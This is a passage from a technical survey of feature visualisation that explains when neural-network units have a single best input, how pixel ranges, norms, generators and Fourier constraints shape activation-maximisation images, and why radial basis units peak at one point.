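The construction extends to any number of inputs. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022) gives an explicit construction of a hat function centred on a chosen point y. For each input coordinate, two ReLUs build a piece that equals 1 when the coordinate matches y and less than 1 otherwise. A final ReLU adds up the pieces for s coordinates and subtracts s − 1. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 only if all s coordinates match. If s covers every input, y is the only maximiser. If some coordinates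 are left out, they can vary freely, and the maximisers again form a line, a plane or something larger. With two or more inputs, a single hidden ReLU layer with a linear output cannot produce a bump that is zero outside a limited area, because every crease it makes extends to infinity. He, Li and colleagues (2018) prove in *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* that at least two hidden layers are necessary for the tent-like functions that engineers use to approximate surfaces in two or more dimensions.

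The width of the layers matters more. In the tent example, the first layer is wider than the input, with two units for a single number. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) studies networks in which no layer has more units than there are inputs, and the activation function is the ReLU or any continuous, strictly monotonic function. It proves that the set of inputs for which one output exceeds all others is made up of connected parts that each extend to infinity.

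A narrow network with two or more inputs cannot have even a local peak at a single point, because such a peak would contradict the theorem. If a unit had one, we could draw a small sphere around it on which every activation is lower, then choose a threshold between the highest activation on the sphere and the activation at the peak. The inputs whose activation exceeds the threshold would include an isolated region around the peak, enclosed by the sphere. Adding a second output that always equals the threshold would make this region a bounded part of a decision region, which the theorem excludes.

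*On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) restates the result for ReLU networks with one output, and its version includes the set of inputs at which the output exactly equals a threshold. If a unit in a narrow ReLU network has a maximum, taking that maximum as the threshold shows that the unit reaches it at arbitrarily large inputs.

Neuroscientists found the same restriction. DiMattina and Zhang consider networks in which every neuron's response increases with its total input, no layer is larger than the one before, and the connections between layers are non-degenerate (roughly, no neuron's set of weights is a combination of the others'). In these networks the response has no peak, so the strongest stimulus always lies on the edge of the range the experimenter allows. This is because the gradient at the input is a product of matrices, none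 of which can turn a non-zero list of numbers into zeros, so the response always rises in some direction.

The condition concerns only the neurons that connect the measured one to the input, which DiMattina and Zhang call its functional network. So a brain area may contain far more neurons than the area before it, and the condition can still hold for a particular cell. Convolutional classifiers often violate the condition. For example, a layer with 64 channels that keeps the picture's full size has 64 numbers for every three in the input. The theorems therefore don't rule out peaks in such networks.

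A deep ReLU unit is bounded only if its final slope is zero or less along every ray, so a single exception in a space of 154,587 dimensions makes it unbounded. Ordinary training does not enforce this condition. Most units in a ReLU classifier are therefore probably unbounded, though this is a guess from the geometry, not a measurement. The rising class scores that Linse and colleagues recorded on ResNet18 are consistent with this guess but cannot confirm it, since the scores might stop rising at some higher value.

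### Bounded responses without a best input

An upper limit on the activation does not by itself give a unit a preferred input. The gradient of a sigmoid unit is f′(t)·w, where t is the weighted sum and f′(t) is the sigmoid's slope at t, so it always points along w. The search therefore follows the same line for a sigmoid unit as for a ReLU unit with the same weights, and only its speed differs. The sigmoid's slope falls from 0.25 at t = 0 to about 0.00005 at t = 10. A search that stops when the activation hardly rises will stop near t = 10 and appear to have converged, although the input could keep growing without limit.

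Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, describe sigmoidal functions as saturating at a finite maximum as their argument goes to infinity. Strictly, this limit is a supremum rather than a maximum. Its height doesn't matter. Their sigmoid runs from 0 to 2, and they note that rescaling it is equivalent to changing the next layer's weights on its output.

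For deep networks with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, Ziyin and colleagues prove that the output tends to a constant along every direction, though the constant may differ between directions. Such a unit is always bounded but may not have a maximum. The function tanh(tanh(x)) approaches 0.76 from below but never reaches it, whereas tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) peaks at 1.52 at x = 0 and falls towards 0 on both sides. As with ReLUs, a peak requires several units with opposing effects.

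The probability that a classifier assigns to a class cannot exceed 1. Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues shows that one class's probability approaches 1 along almost every ray in a ReLU network's input space, provided that no two classes have identical slopes on any region. In the ray's last region, every class score is a straight line in β, and the lead of the class with the largest slope grows without limit. For two classes with slopes 3 and 1 and no constant terms, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−2β)), which is 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 5. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating the condition on slopes.

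The theorem guarantees that some class approaches probability 1, and the ray determines which class. If a particular class has the steepest score along some ray, its probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, because softmax always gives every other class a positive probability. A search for the input that maximises that class's probability therefore has no best input.

Hein and colleagues also measured the smallest factor by which they had to multiply the pixels of uniform random noise images before the classifier was 99.9% confident. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 28.1 for house numbers (SVHN), and 8.1 and 9.9 for two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They then trained new networks to be unsure about noise. This raised the median to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, but only to 49.8 for SVHN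 and 45.3 for CIFAR-10, and left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Such training may increase the factor needed, but it cannot remove the high confidence on scaled noise, because the network remains piecewise affine. Most of the multiplied images exceed the permitted pixel range, so they are not valid images.

Changing the output does more, as in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024), which adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The score of this class is a positively weighted sum of the squared activations in the last hidden layer. Squares grow faster than the activations themselves, so this score overtakes the others far from the data. Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network the extra class has the highest probability in the limit along almost every ray. The probability of every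 original class then falls towards 0 far away, so a search that maximises it should favour inputs closer to the origin. The remaining rays could still prevent a maximum, and the raw class scores still grow as before.

Layer normalisation bounds a unit in another way. Transformers use it throughout. It takes the list h of numbers in a layer, subtracts their mean m and divides by their standard deviation:

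LN(h) = (h − m) / √(v + ε),

where v is the variance of the list and ε is a small constant, typically 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. The squares of the d numbers in LN(h) can add up to at most d. A unit that computes w·LN(h) + b therefore never exceeds ‖w‖√d + b, however large h becomes. Rashid and colleagues conclude that a network with layer normalisation does not become arbitrarily confident far from its data, since everything after the normalisation stays bounded. A skip connection that carries the input around the normalisation would escape this bound.

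According to the same paper, batch normalisation gives no such guarantee. It uses a mean and variance from the training data, so it keeps the scores bounded only for the training images. The mean and variance are fixed after training, which makes the operation another affine step, so a ReLU network that includes it is still piecewise affine.

When ε is zero, multiplying h by a positive number or adding the same number to every entry leaves LN(h) unchanged. For a unit with weights (2, −1, −1) and no bias, the list (2, −1, −1) gives the highest possible value, √18 (about 4.243), and so do (20, −10, −10) and (12, 9, 9). The list (1, 0, −1) gives 3.67. The unit has a maximum that picks out a pattern, but infinitely many lists reach that maximum, and a search returns whichever of them it reaches first.

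The usual ε, added to prevent division by zero, turns the shared maximum into a supremum that no input reaches. For the list c·(2, −1, −1), the unit now gives 6c/√(2c² + 0.00001). This is 1.73 at c = 0.001, 4.14 at c = 0.01 and 4.24263 at c = 1, and it keeps rising towards √18 (4.24264) without reaching it. In 32-bit arithmetic, ε is lost to rounding once c passes about 20, so the computed activation is then flat and the difference is invisible in practice. If ReLU layers come before the normalisation, the activation instead settles towards a limit along each ray, and may approach that limit from above or below.

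Ziomek and Whittle (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, show that the bound holds even for infinitely wide networks trained until they converge. One layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps its output bounded, even for inputs far from the training data, while a broad class of networks without it can produce extremely large outputs for certain inputs. In their experiments with networks of ordinary width, the outputs of standard networks often grew out of control outside the training range, and a single normalisation layer largely prevented this. Their result concerns only the size of the output, and a bounded output may still lack a best input, as the example with ε shows.

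### Which units have a preferred input

The table is for units with at least two inputs, except for the tent, and the inputs can be any size. "Final slope" is the activation's slope far out along a ray from the origin.

| Unit | Bounded above? | Has a maximum? | Exactly one best input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product unit with ReLU, leaky ReLU or no activation function | no | no | no |
| Dot-product unit with sigmoid or tanh | yes | no | no |
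| Dot-product unit with clipped ramp | yes | yes | no, half of the input space |
| Dot-product unit with Gaussian bump or sine | yes | yes | no, one plane or many parallel planes |
| Deep unit in a ReLU network | only if no ray has a positive final slope | whenever it is bounded | sometimes, but never if no layer is wider than the input |
| The tent max(0, 1 − \|x\|) | yes | yes | yes, x = 0 |
| Deep unit in a tanh network | yes | sometimes | sometimes, with the same restriction on width |
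| Softmax probability of a class in a ReLU network | yes | no, if the class has the steepest score on some ray | no, under the same condition |
| Dot-product unit on a layer-normalised input, ε = 0 | yes | yes | no, all rescaled and shifted copies |
| Dot-product unit on a layer-normalised input, ε > 0 | yes | no | no |

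## How limits on the input create a maximum

The table above allows inputs of any size, but pixel values are limited. A pixel value records how bright one colour is at one point, and cameras and image files give it a fixed range, which we can rescale to run from 0 to 1. Every picture given to a 227-by-227 colour classifier therefore lies in a box with 154,587 dimensions and sides of length 1. Any unit with a continuous response has a maximum on that box, even if its response would grow without limit outside it. The limit also affects where the maximum is, and so what the picture looks like.

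### Why a box is enough

The extreme value theorem says that any continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum. "Bounded" means that no input in the set exceeds some fixed size, and "closed" means that the set includes its own edge. To see why the theorem holds, consider pictures with two pixels, where the possible pictures fill a square. We cut the square into four equal squares, edges included. The supremum of the response a on the whole square is the largest of the suprema on the four parts, so at least one part has the same supremum as the whole. (If the response had no upper limit on the square, it would have none on at least one part.) We keep that part, cut it into four, and repeat. The squares shrink towards a single picture p. Because the response is continuous, its values on a tiny square containing p are all close to a(p), and so is their supremum. But the supremum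 is the same at every stage, so it must equal a(p), and p is a best picture.

The conclusion can fail if any of the conditions fails. Without a bound, a ReLU unit has no maximum. If pixels could get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, a unit with positive weights would have no best picture either. This can happen in a real search when each pixel is computed as the sigmoid of a free number, a convenient way to keep pixels in range, because the sigmoid never reaches 1. The free numbers then drift upwards for as long as the search runs, though the picture soon stops changing visibly.

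Continuity is rarely a problem, since convolutions, pooling, ReLUs and sigmoids are all continuous. An exception is a sparse autoencoder that keeps only its few largest latents and sets the rest to zero, because a latent can drop abruptly to zero when another overtakes it. Even then, some image file gives the highest activation. Files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so there are only finitely many possible files of a given size.

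The theorem doesn't say that there is only one best picture, or that gradient ascent will find it.

### Four limits and one unit

A unit with weights (3, 1), no bias and a ReLU outputs 3x₁ + x₂ for positive inputs. If each input must lie between 0 and 1, the best input is (1, 1), with output 4, because both weights are positive. A unit with weights (1, 3) has the same best input and the same maximum output, so someone who saw only the two pictures would conclude that the units detect the same thing. Under this limit, only the sign of each weight affects the best input, which is 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative.

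If the limit is instead that the L2 norm, the ordinary length √(x₁² + x₂²), is at most 1, the best input points in the same direction as the weights. It is (3, 1)/√10, or about (0.95, 0.32), and the output is 3.16. If the L1 norm, |x₁| + |x₂|, is limited to 1, the best input is (1, 0), because a unit of x₁ adds 3 to the output and a unit of x₂ adds only 1. In a full image, the best input under this limit would light a single pixel.

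The fourth option sets no hard limit and subtracts a penalty. The search maximises

3x₁ + x₂ − λ(x₁² + x₂²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope with respect to x₁ is 3 − 2λx₁, which is zero at x₁ = 3/(2λ), and the slope with respect to x₂ is zero at x₂ = 1/(2λ). The best input is therefore w/(2λ). It points along the weights, and the researcher's choice of λ sets its brightness.

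| Limit | Best input for weights (3, 1) | Output | Best input for weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input from 0 to 1 | (1, 1) | 4 | (1, 1) |
| L2 norm at most 1 | (0.95, 0.32) | 3.16 | (0.32, 0.95) |
| L1 norm at most 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | (0, 1) |
| Penalty λ‖x‖² with λ = 0.5 | (3, 1) | 10 | (1, 3) |

The box is the only one of these limits that describes the pictures a network can actually receive, but it is also the only one that does not distinguish the two units. The L2 limits are more informative here because, for a single dot-product unit, they return the weights.

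With a bias, the choice of limit can also determine whether the unit activates at all. If the bias is −3.5, the unit still outputs 0.5 at (1, 1). But for inputs with an L2 norm of at most 1, the weighted sum plus the bias is at most 3.16 − 3.5, which is negative, so the unit outputs 0 for all of them and they tie for the maximum.

### Limits on size

The oldest limit used in activation maximisation is a fixed norm, which Erhan and colleagues imposed by rescaling the input after every step. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) used a norm of 1. Le and colleagues had trained a nine-layer network on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, and one of its neurons separated faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". To check what the neuron responded to, they looked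 at the 48 test images that activated it most and searched for the input of norm 1 with the highest activation. The search produced a recognisable face. They used both checks because a search can get stuck at a local peak and the top images can reflect noise.

Paria, Santara and colleagues (2016), in *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition*, define the visualisation of a unit as the input of L2 norm 1 that activates it most. They fix the norm to prevent the input from becoming unbounded. For a first-layer unit this gives the closed form w/‖w‖, as for the unit (3, 1) above. They point out that the ReLU can have several solutions, which fits the tie in the example with a bias, and that the activation functions make a closed form hard to find in deeper layers. Their main interest was training. Since a first-layer unit's picture is proportional to its weights, they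 could make the pictures smoother by penalising rough weights during training. They report better accuracy on two standard image datasets when they combined this penalty with others.

The best input can depend on whether the norm must equal some value or be at most that value. Both limits give the same answer for a single dot-product unit that can become active within the limit, because its best input is as large as allowed. They can give different answers for a deep unit. The previous section described a unit of one input x whose activation rises to 4 at x = 3 and falls to 0 at x = 7. If the size of x may be at most 5, the best input is 3. If it must be exactly 5, the only choices are 5 and −5, with activations of 2 and 1, so the search misses the peak. If it may be at most 1, the best input is 1, and the result gives no sign of a peak further out.

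A penalty on the squared norm, which Simonyan's group used for their class images, also guarantees a maximum. In a ReLU network, the activation rises no faster than some steepest slope L, so at distance r from the zero image it is at most a(0) + Lr. Once r exceeds L/λ, the penalty λr² is larger than the greatest possible increase in activation, Lr, and the penalised score is below its value at zero. Any maximum must therefore lie within L/λ of the zero image, and the extreme value theorem guarantees that one exists there. This holds for every positive λ, although a small λ allows very large images.

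The square is essential, because with a penalty of λ‖x‖, no value of λ gives a useful picture. As the input gets longer in the direction of the weights (3, 1), the activation grows by 3.16 per unit of length and the penalty grows by λ. If λ is 3, the score still grows without limit, and if λ is 4, the best input is the blank image.

In practice, researchers often apply the squared penalty as decay. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues writes the step as

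x_{t+1} = (1 − λ)x_t + gradient,

so the search shrinks the image slightly and then adds the gradient. For the unit (3, 1) with λ = 0.1, the image stops changing at (30, 10), where the shrinkage exactly cancels the gradient. The zero image is usually the dataset's average image, because the pipeline subtracts that average first, so decay pulls the picture towards the average and not towards black.

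### Rules that steer but do not bound

Most of the other rules are meant to remove the speckle that an unrestricted search produces. They change the resulting picture, but on their own they don't guarantee that a best one exists.

Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. With this penalty, a two-pixel unit with weights (3, 1) has the score 3x₁ + x₂ − λ|x₁ − x₂|. A flat picture (t, t) has no penalty, so its score of 4t grows without limit as t increases. The penalty can also hide what a unit detects. For an edge detector with weights (1, −1), any λ above 1 makes flat pictures score highest, with an output of 0. *Feature Visualization* similarly notes that penalties on fine detail discourage real edges along with noise.

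Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Suppose each of two pixels keeps three quarters of its value and takes a quarter of its neighbour's, after which the search adds 0.1 times the weights (3, 1). The blur doesn't change the sum of the pixels, so the sum rises by 0.4 at every step without limit. The blur halves the difference between them and the search then adds 0.2 to it, so the difference settles at 0.4. After 100 steps from a blank image, the pixels are about (20.2, 19.8), compared with (30, 10) without the blur. According to *Feature Visualization*, blurring amounts to a squared penalty on each frequency in the image, weighted towards the high ones. The overall brightness has frequency zero, so this penalty doesn't affect it. A bilateral filter, a form of blur that preserves edges, loses less detail. The survey notes that the blurring step can be any operation, including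 one with no gradient, which makes it more flexible than a penalty.

With random jitter, rotation and scaling, the program shifts the image by a few pixels, turns it by a few degrees or resizes it slightly before each step. In effect, the search then maximises the unit's average activation over these changes. For a dot-product unit, this is the same as averaging the weights. If jitter swaps the two pixels half the time, the unit with weights (3, 1) behaves like (2, 2), which is still unbounded, and the edge detector (1, −1) behaves like (0, 0). Speckle disappears for the same reason, because its sign flips from pixel to pixel and a shift by one pixel turns a gain in activation into a loss. Olah's group found that even small changes are very effective. For most of their pictures they used 2,560 steps, each with two random shifts of up to 16 and 8 pixels, scaling of up to 5% and a rotation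 of up to 5 degrees.

The last steering rule, Fourier parameterisation, changes how the search moves but not what it maximises. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad, slow ones to fine ones. Natural photographs have much more energy in the slow waves, so Olah's group searched over the strengths of the waves, scaled to give each frequency equal energy. This is preconditioning, which makes the search move faster in some directions than in others. *Feature Visualization* notes that it leaves the optima where they are, though it can change which one the search reaches.

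Preconditioning changes the path of the search but does not move the optimum, if there is one. In a two-pixel image, the sum x₁ + x₂ corresponds to the slow wave and the difference x₁ − x₂ to the fine one. Ordinary ascent on a unit with weights w = (3, 1) raises the sum by 4 for every 2 it adds to the difference. If the search moves the difference at a quarter of its normal speed, the image changes along (2.25, 1.75) instead of (3, 1). With a squared penalty, both searches end at w/(2λ). Without any limit there is no end point, so the image depends on the direction of the search, which the researcher's choice of parameterisation has changed. Olah and his co-authors could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Their searches had not converged, since the results kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. With all other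 regularisers off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the fine patterns.

Researchers can combine any of these steering rules with a pixel range. The range then creates the maximum, and the rule affects which image the search reaches.

### Searching among the images a generator can draw

A stronger restriction is to search only among images that a second network can produce. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. It had been trained to reconstruct photographs from the activations in one of the last layers of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. Its output should match the original photograph, cause similar activations in a comparison network, and be indistinguishable from a real photograph to another network. To visualise a unit, the search runs the code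 through the generator and the resulting image through the network under study, then follows the gradient back through both to adjust the code. The generator and the network stay fixed.

A generator alone does not guarantee a maximum, because its input code can grow without limit. Nguyen and colleagues clipped each number in the code to between 0 and three standard deviations, measured on real photographs. The clipped codes fill a closed box, and the generator and the network are both continuous, so the activation has a maximum on that box. Clipping also substantially improved the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues added a norm penalty too, with a weight of only 0.005.

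The pictures were much more natural than those of earlier methods. They were best for CaffeNet itself, worse for the 22-layer GoogLeNet, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. One explanation is that the generator suits networks like the one it learned to invert. The paper also mentions that gradients may pass less well through deep networks.

### Fixing the Fourier magnitudes

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduces MACO, which uses one set of statistics from real photographs instead of a trained generator. Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes at their average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet, and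 searches only over the phases. Fel and colleagues had noticed that the Fourier method of Olah's group, when applied to a vision transformer, produced images with far more energy in the fine waves than photographs have. Images made from older networks did not have this excess.

Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's L2 norm. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of the squared pixel values equals the sum of the squared magnitudes divided by the number of pixels. For two pixels, the magnitudes are |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ − x₂|, and the phases are signs. If the magnitudes are 4 and 2, the only possible images are (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1), and all have a squared norm of (16 + 4)/2 = 10. So MACO fixes both the norm and how it divides among the frequencies. In larger images, most phases are angles that can vary continuously. The set of possible angles is closed and bounded, so a best image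 always exists.

For a dot-product unit, the weighted sum is largest when every wave in the image has the same phase as the matching wave in the weights. The image therefore gets its phases from the unit and its magnitudes from ImageNet. If the unit ignores a wave, that wave still appears at full strength, with its starting phase. Fel's group do not discuss this case, but they note that visualisations often contain unimportant elements. To hide these, they average the gradients over the search and make transparent the parts of the image that received little gradient.

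Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with a search over pixels, using 500 class images for each of three modern classifiers. MACO's images were closer to real photographs of the class on both of their measures. They also transferred better between classifiers. DenseNet, a convolutional classifier, recognised 84% of the images MACO made for FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and 32% of those the Fourier method made. All three measures favour images that look natural, which MACO's should because it copies the spectrum of natural images.

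In a separate test, 174 volunteers saw pictures for a class, then tried to choose which of two copies of a photograph, with different parts covered, would activate the class output more strongly. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.5 times as high with MACO's pictures as with no pictures, and about twice as high with the transparent version. Pictures from the Fourier method gave no significant improvement. The test covered only class outputs, such as "broccoli" or "peacock", which are the easiest units to name.

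The restrictions lower the activation the search can reach. On FlexiViT, MACO's images reached an average class score of 5.12. Without transparency, random cropping and added noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the images were further from real photographs. The choice of limits therefore sets the trade-off between high activation and natural images.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses MACO to draw the six units that contributed most to a classifier's decision, then matches the drawing to a written description. For a vision transformer, the drawing preserved the original prediction with an accuracy of 0.11 when it used ordinary units and 0.99 when it used the latents of a sparse autoencoder. For a ResNet-50, the accuracies were 0.92 and 0.83 respectively. Because the limit on the image was the same throughout,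 these results show that a good limit cannot make up for a poorly chosen unit.

### A penalty as a belief about images

Many of these rules have a common interpretation in terms of probability. Suppose p(x) is the probability of meeting image x before we know anything about the unit, called the prior, and p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to class y given that image. The most probable image for the class is the one that maximises

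log p(y|x) + log p(x).

The first term increases with the evidence for the class, and the second, log p(x), takes the place of the subtracted penalty. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, log p(x) is −λ‖x‖² plus a constant, which gives the squared norm penalty. A total variation penalty corresponds to a prior that gives smooth images higher probability, and no penalty corresponds to a prior that makes all images equally likely. That last prior cannot exist if pixel values are unbounded, because its probabilities could not add up to 1.

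The survey by Nguyen's group uses this idea to put different methods into one formula. Each step moves the image towards the class, moves it towards a more probable image, and adds a little random noise for variety. The methods differ in the sizes of these three steps and in the prior. The interpretation is exact if the search maximises the logarithm of the softmax probability. It is looser for the raw activation, which most researchers use, because an activation is not the logarithm of a probability. In the Gaussian case, completing the square shows that the search minimises the distance from w/(2λ), which will matter for distance-based units.

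The most probable image under a prior can still be unlike the images the prior usually produces. Under a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 154,587 dimensions, the most probable image is the zero image, a uniform grey, but almost every random draw looks like noise and lies at a distance of about √154,587, or 393, from it. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this mismatch to argue against activation maximisation in general, since even with a good prior, the single best image may be an extreme that the network would never receive as input.

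### A collection of images instead of one

The paper's alternative is to look for a distribution of images. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the unit's activation. Among all distributions q whose average activation is at least m, choose the one closest to p, where closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)),

which is zero when q and p are the same. The solution is

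q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β grows with the target m. Each natural image keeps its place in the collection, but its probability rises with its activation.

Suppose three images have activations 0, 5 and 10 and probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With β = 0.5 the new probabilities are 0.26, 0.31 and 0.43, and the average activation is 5.8. Activation maximisation would show only the third image. A rule that keeps every image above a threshold of 4 would show the second image 90% of the time, although it only just passes. The paper calls this boundary bias, and argues that it also makes dataset examples sensitive to the exact threshold.

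The formula works only if Z is finite, so p must fall off fast enough to offset the growth of exp(β s(x)). This always holds for images with a fixed pixel range if the activation is continuous. It also holds for a dot-product unit if p is Gaussian. With a Gaussian p of spread 1 and the unit (3, 1), q is the same Gaussian with its centre moved to β(3, 1). This method therefore doesn't need a best input, but it still needs p to limit the images and the researcher to choose m.

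To sample images from q, the paper uses a diffusion model and nudges each denoising step in the direction that raises the unit's activation on the predicted final image. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the soft rule stayed closer to p than a hard threshold with the same average activation. The larger test used 100 random latents from a variant of a sparse autoencoder on DINOv3, a vision model. It compared the method with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate images that strongly activate the unit, with every method tuned to reach activations similar to those of the top dataset examples.

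| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP score | NRQM score | Human rating, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| KL-minimal method | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM automatically measure image quality, and a diffusion model trained on photographs should score well on them whether or not its images explain the unit. The ratings are better evidence because the raters judged how clearly four images shared a meaning without knowing which method had made them. But there were only four human raters (two language models also took part and preferred the same method), and images can clearly share a meaning that isn't the correct one. The method is also slower than activation maximisation and uses more memory.

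Another experiment in the paper added a second goal to the search, agreement with a fixed text description, and raised that goal's strength while keeping the latent's activation at about 16 to 18. The pictures changed completely. Very different images can therefore activate a unit about equally, and with any of the methods in this section, the other parts of the search determine which one appears.

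### The unit or the prior

The main objection to strong priors is that a picture may reflect the prior rather than what the unit detects. *Feature Visualization* says that with a learned prior it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from which source. Fel's group call it impossible to separate them, so they avoided using a generator. The generator experiments give some support to this worry. Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers tended to give repeated fragments, while codes from a later layer gave one coherent object, even though the network under study was the same. Nguyen and his co-authors conclude that the classifier does represent the overall structure of objects, but the choice of generator evidently affects whether that structure appears.

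They acknowledge in their survey that a powerful prior carries a higher risk of misleading pictures, but point out that their generator can also draw unnatural images, including blurry and cut-up ones. In one test, they trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels in the wrong order. The generator had learned from normal photographs, but the pictures it produced for this network also had the wrong colours, so the prior could not have dictated the colours.

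In a second case, Nguyen's group searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds. The generator had drawn birds for other units, so the captioning network was the likely reason they were missing. The group then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned one. This is stronger evidence than the colour test because the result from a real photograph agreed with those from synthesised images.

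These cases show that a learned prior can reveal surprising facts about a network, but not that it always does. A generator could hardly display a pattern that it cannot draw. Simpler limits also restrict what the pictures can show, as in the examples of total variation and the pixel box. A sensible check is to compare units under the same limit. If two units give different pictures from the same starting points, the difference must come from the units, but anything that appears in every picture may come from the limit.

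The check cannot reveal patterns that the limit excludes. If a unit responds to speckle, for example, a method designed to remove speckle will not show it. Fel's group acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, and *A Distributional View* acknowledges that a prior of natural images may miss unnatural patterns that the model uses.

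## Units whose response is largest at exactly one input

In the previous section, the researcher limited the search by choosing a pixel range, a norm or a penalty. A unit has a best input without any such limit if its output depends on the distance between the input and a stored vector, and falls as that distance grows. The output is then highest at exactly one input, the stored vector.

### Radial units

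The classic example is the radial unit, which Broomhead and Lowe (1988) used to build a whole network in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*. They treated learning as fitting a surface that passes through or close to data points with known target values. Each hidden unit stores a centre c, a vector of the same length as the input x, and outputs φ(‖x − c‖), where φ is a fixed function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. Because the centres stay fixed, the best weights can be found by solving a set of linear equations, whereas ordinary training can get stuck at a poor solution.

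Broomhead and Lowe spread the centres evenly over the region that contains data or used some of the training points as centres. When a centre is a training point, the unit responds most strongly to a real example that the designer picked before training began.

They left φ general. The usual choice today is a Gaussian bump, which gives

a(x) = exp(−‖x − c‖²).

A unit with centre (3, 1) outputs 1 for the input (3, 1), 0.37 for (2, 1), 0.018 for (1, 1) and 0.000045 for (6, 2), which is twice the centre. A dot-product unit with weights (3, 1) would output 10 for the centre and 20 for (6, 2).

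The centre is the only best input. The squared distance ‖x − c‖² is a sum of squares, one for each input number, so it is never negative and is zero only if every number matches. Since exp(−t) falls as t rises, the activation is at most 1 and reaches 1 only at x = c. A dot-product unit with a Gaussian activation function, as shown in an earlier section, has a whole plane of best inputs. The radial unit's output is a product of separate bumps, exp(−(x₁ − 3)²) × exp(−(x₂ − 1)²) in the example, so a mismatch in any one number lowers it.

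The inputs that share a given activation v lie at distance √(−ln v) from the centre. They form a circle for a unit with two inputs, a sphere for three, and a hypersphere for more. Inputs with an activation of 0.5 lie 0.83 from the centre, and those with an activation of 0.1 lie 1.52 away. In contrast, the two-input ReLU unit in the first section has an activation of 4 along a line of inputs that extends to infinity.

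Broomhead and Lowe used this difference to argue for their design. A hidden layer of radial units divides the input space into spherical regions, so one layer can pick out separate regions that belong to the same class. Dot-product units would traditionally need two hidden layers to do this. The regions have soft edges because the Gaussian never quite reaches zero, but at a distance of 5 it is only about 10⁻¹¹.

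In *Metric as Transform*, Sapkota shows that distances from several centres can also identify the input exactly, as a satellite navigation receiver works out its position. With N inputs, N + 1 centres are enough if they are in general position (for two inputs, not all on one line). Suppose the centres are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), and the squared distances are 5, 13 and 2. Subtracting the second from the first gives 8x₁ − 16 = −8, so x₁ = 1. Subtracting the third from the first gives 6x₂ − 9 = 3, so x₂ = 2. Only the input (1, 2) fits. Dot-product units can also identify the input with N independent weighted sums, but a ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which loses their values.

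The gradient of a radial unit is 2(c − x)·a(x), which points straight at the centre c from every other input, so gradient ascent has no other peak to reach. But the gradient shrinks quickly with distance from the centre. Its length is 0.74 at distance 1, 0.0007 at distance 3 and about 10⁻¹⁰ at distance 5, where the search would stall as it does for an inactive ReLU. Climbing the logarithm of the activation, −‖x − c‖², avoids this, because it has the same peak and its gradient, 2(c − x), does not shrink far from the centre. With a step size of 0.1, each step then covers a fifth of the remaining distance, and 20 steps leave about 1% of the original distance. The final input hardly depends on when the search stops, whereas for a ReLU unit it does.

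The plain formula works poorly with many inputs because its gradient becomes tiny. If every value in a picture of 154,587 numbers differs from the centre by 0.1, the squared distance is about 1,546, and a computer rounds exp(−1546) to zero. Designers therefore usually divide the squared distance by a width, which doesn't move the peak.

### Which functions of a distance have one peak

*Assorted Notes on Radial Basis Functions* gives the general form φ(d(x, c)), where d is any metric, so the function need not be Gaussian or use straight-line distance. A metric is a measure of distance that is zero between a point and itself, positive between different points, and the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

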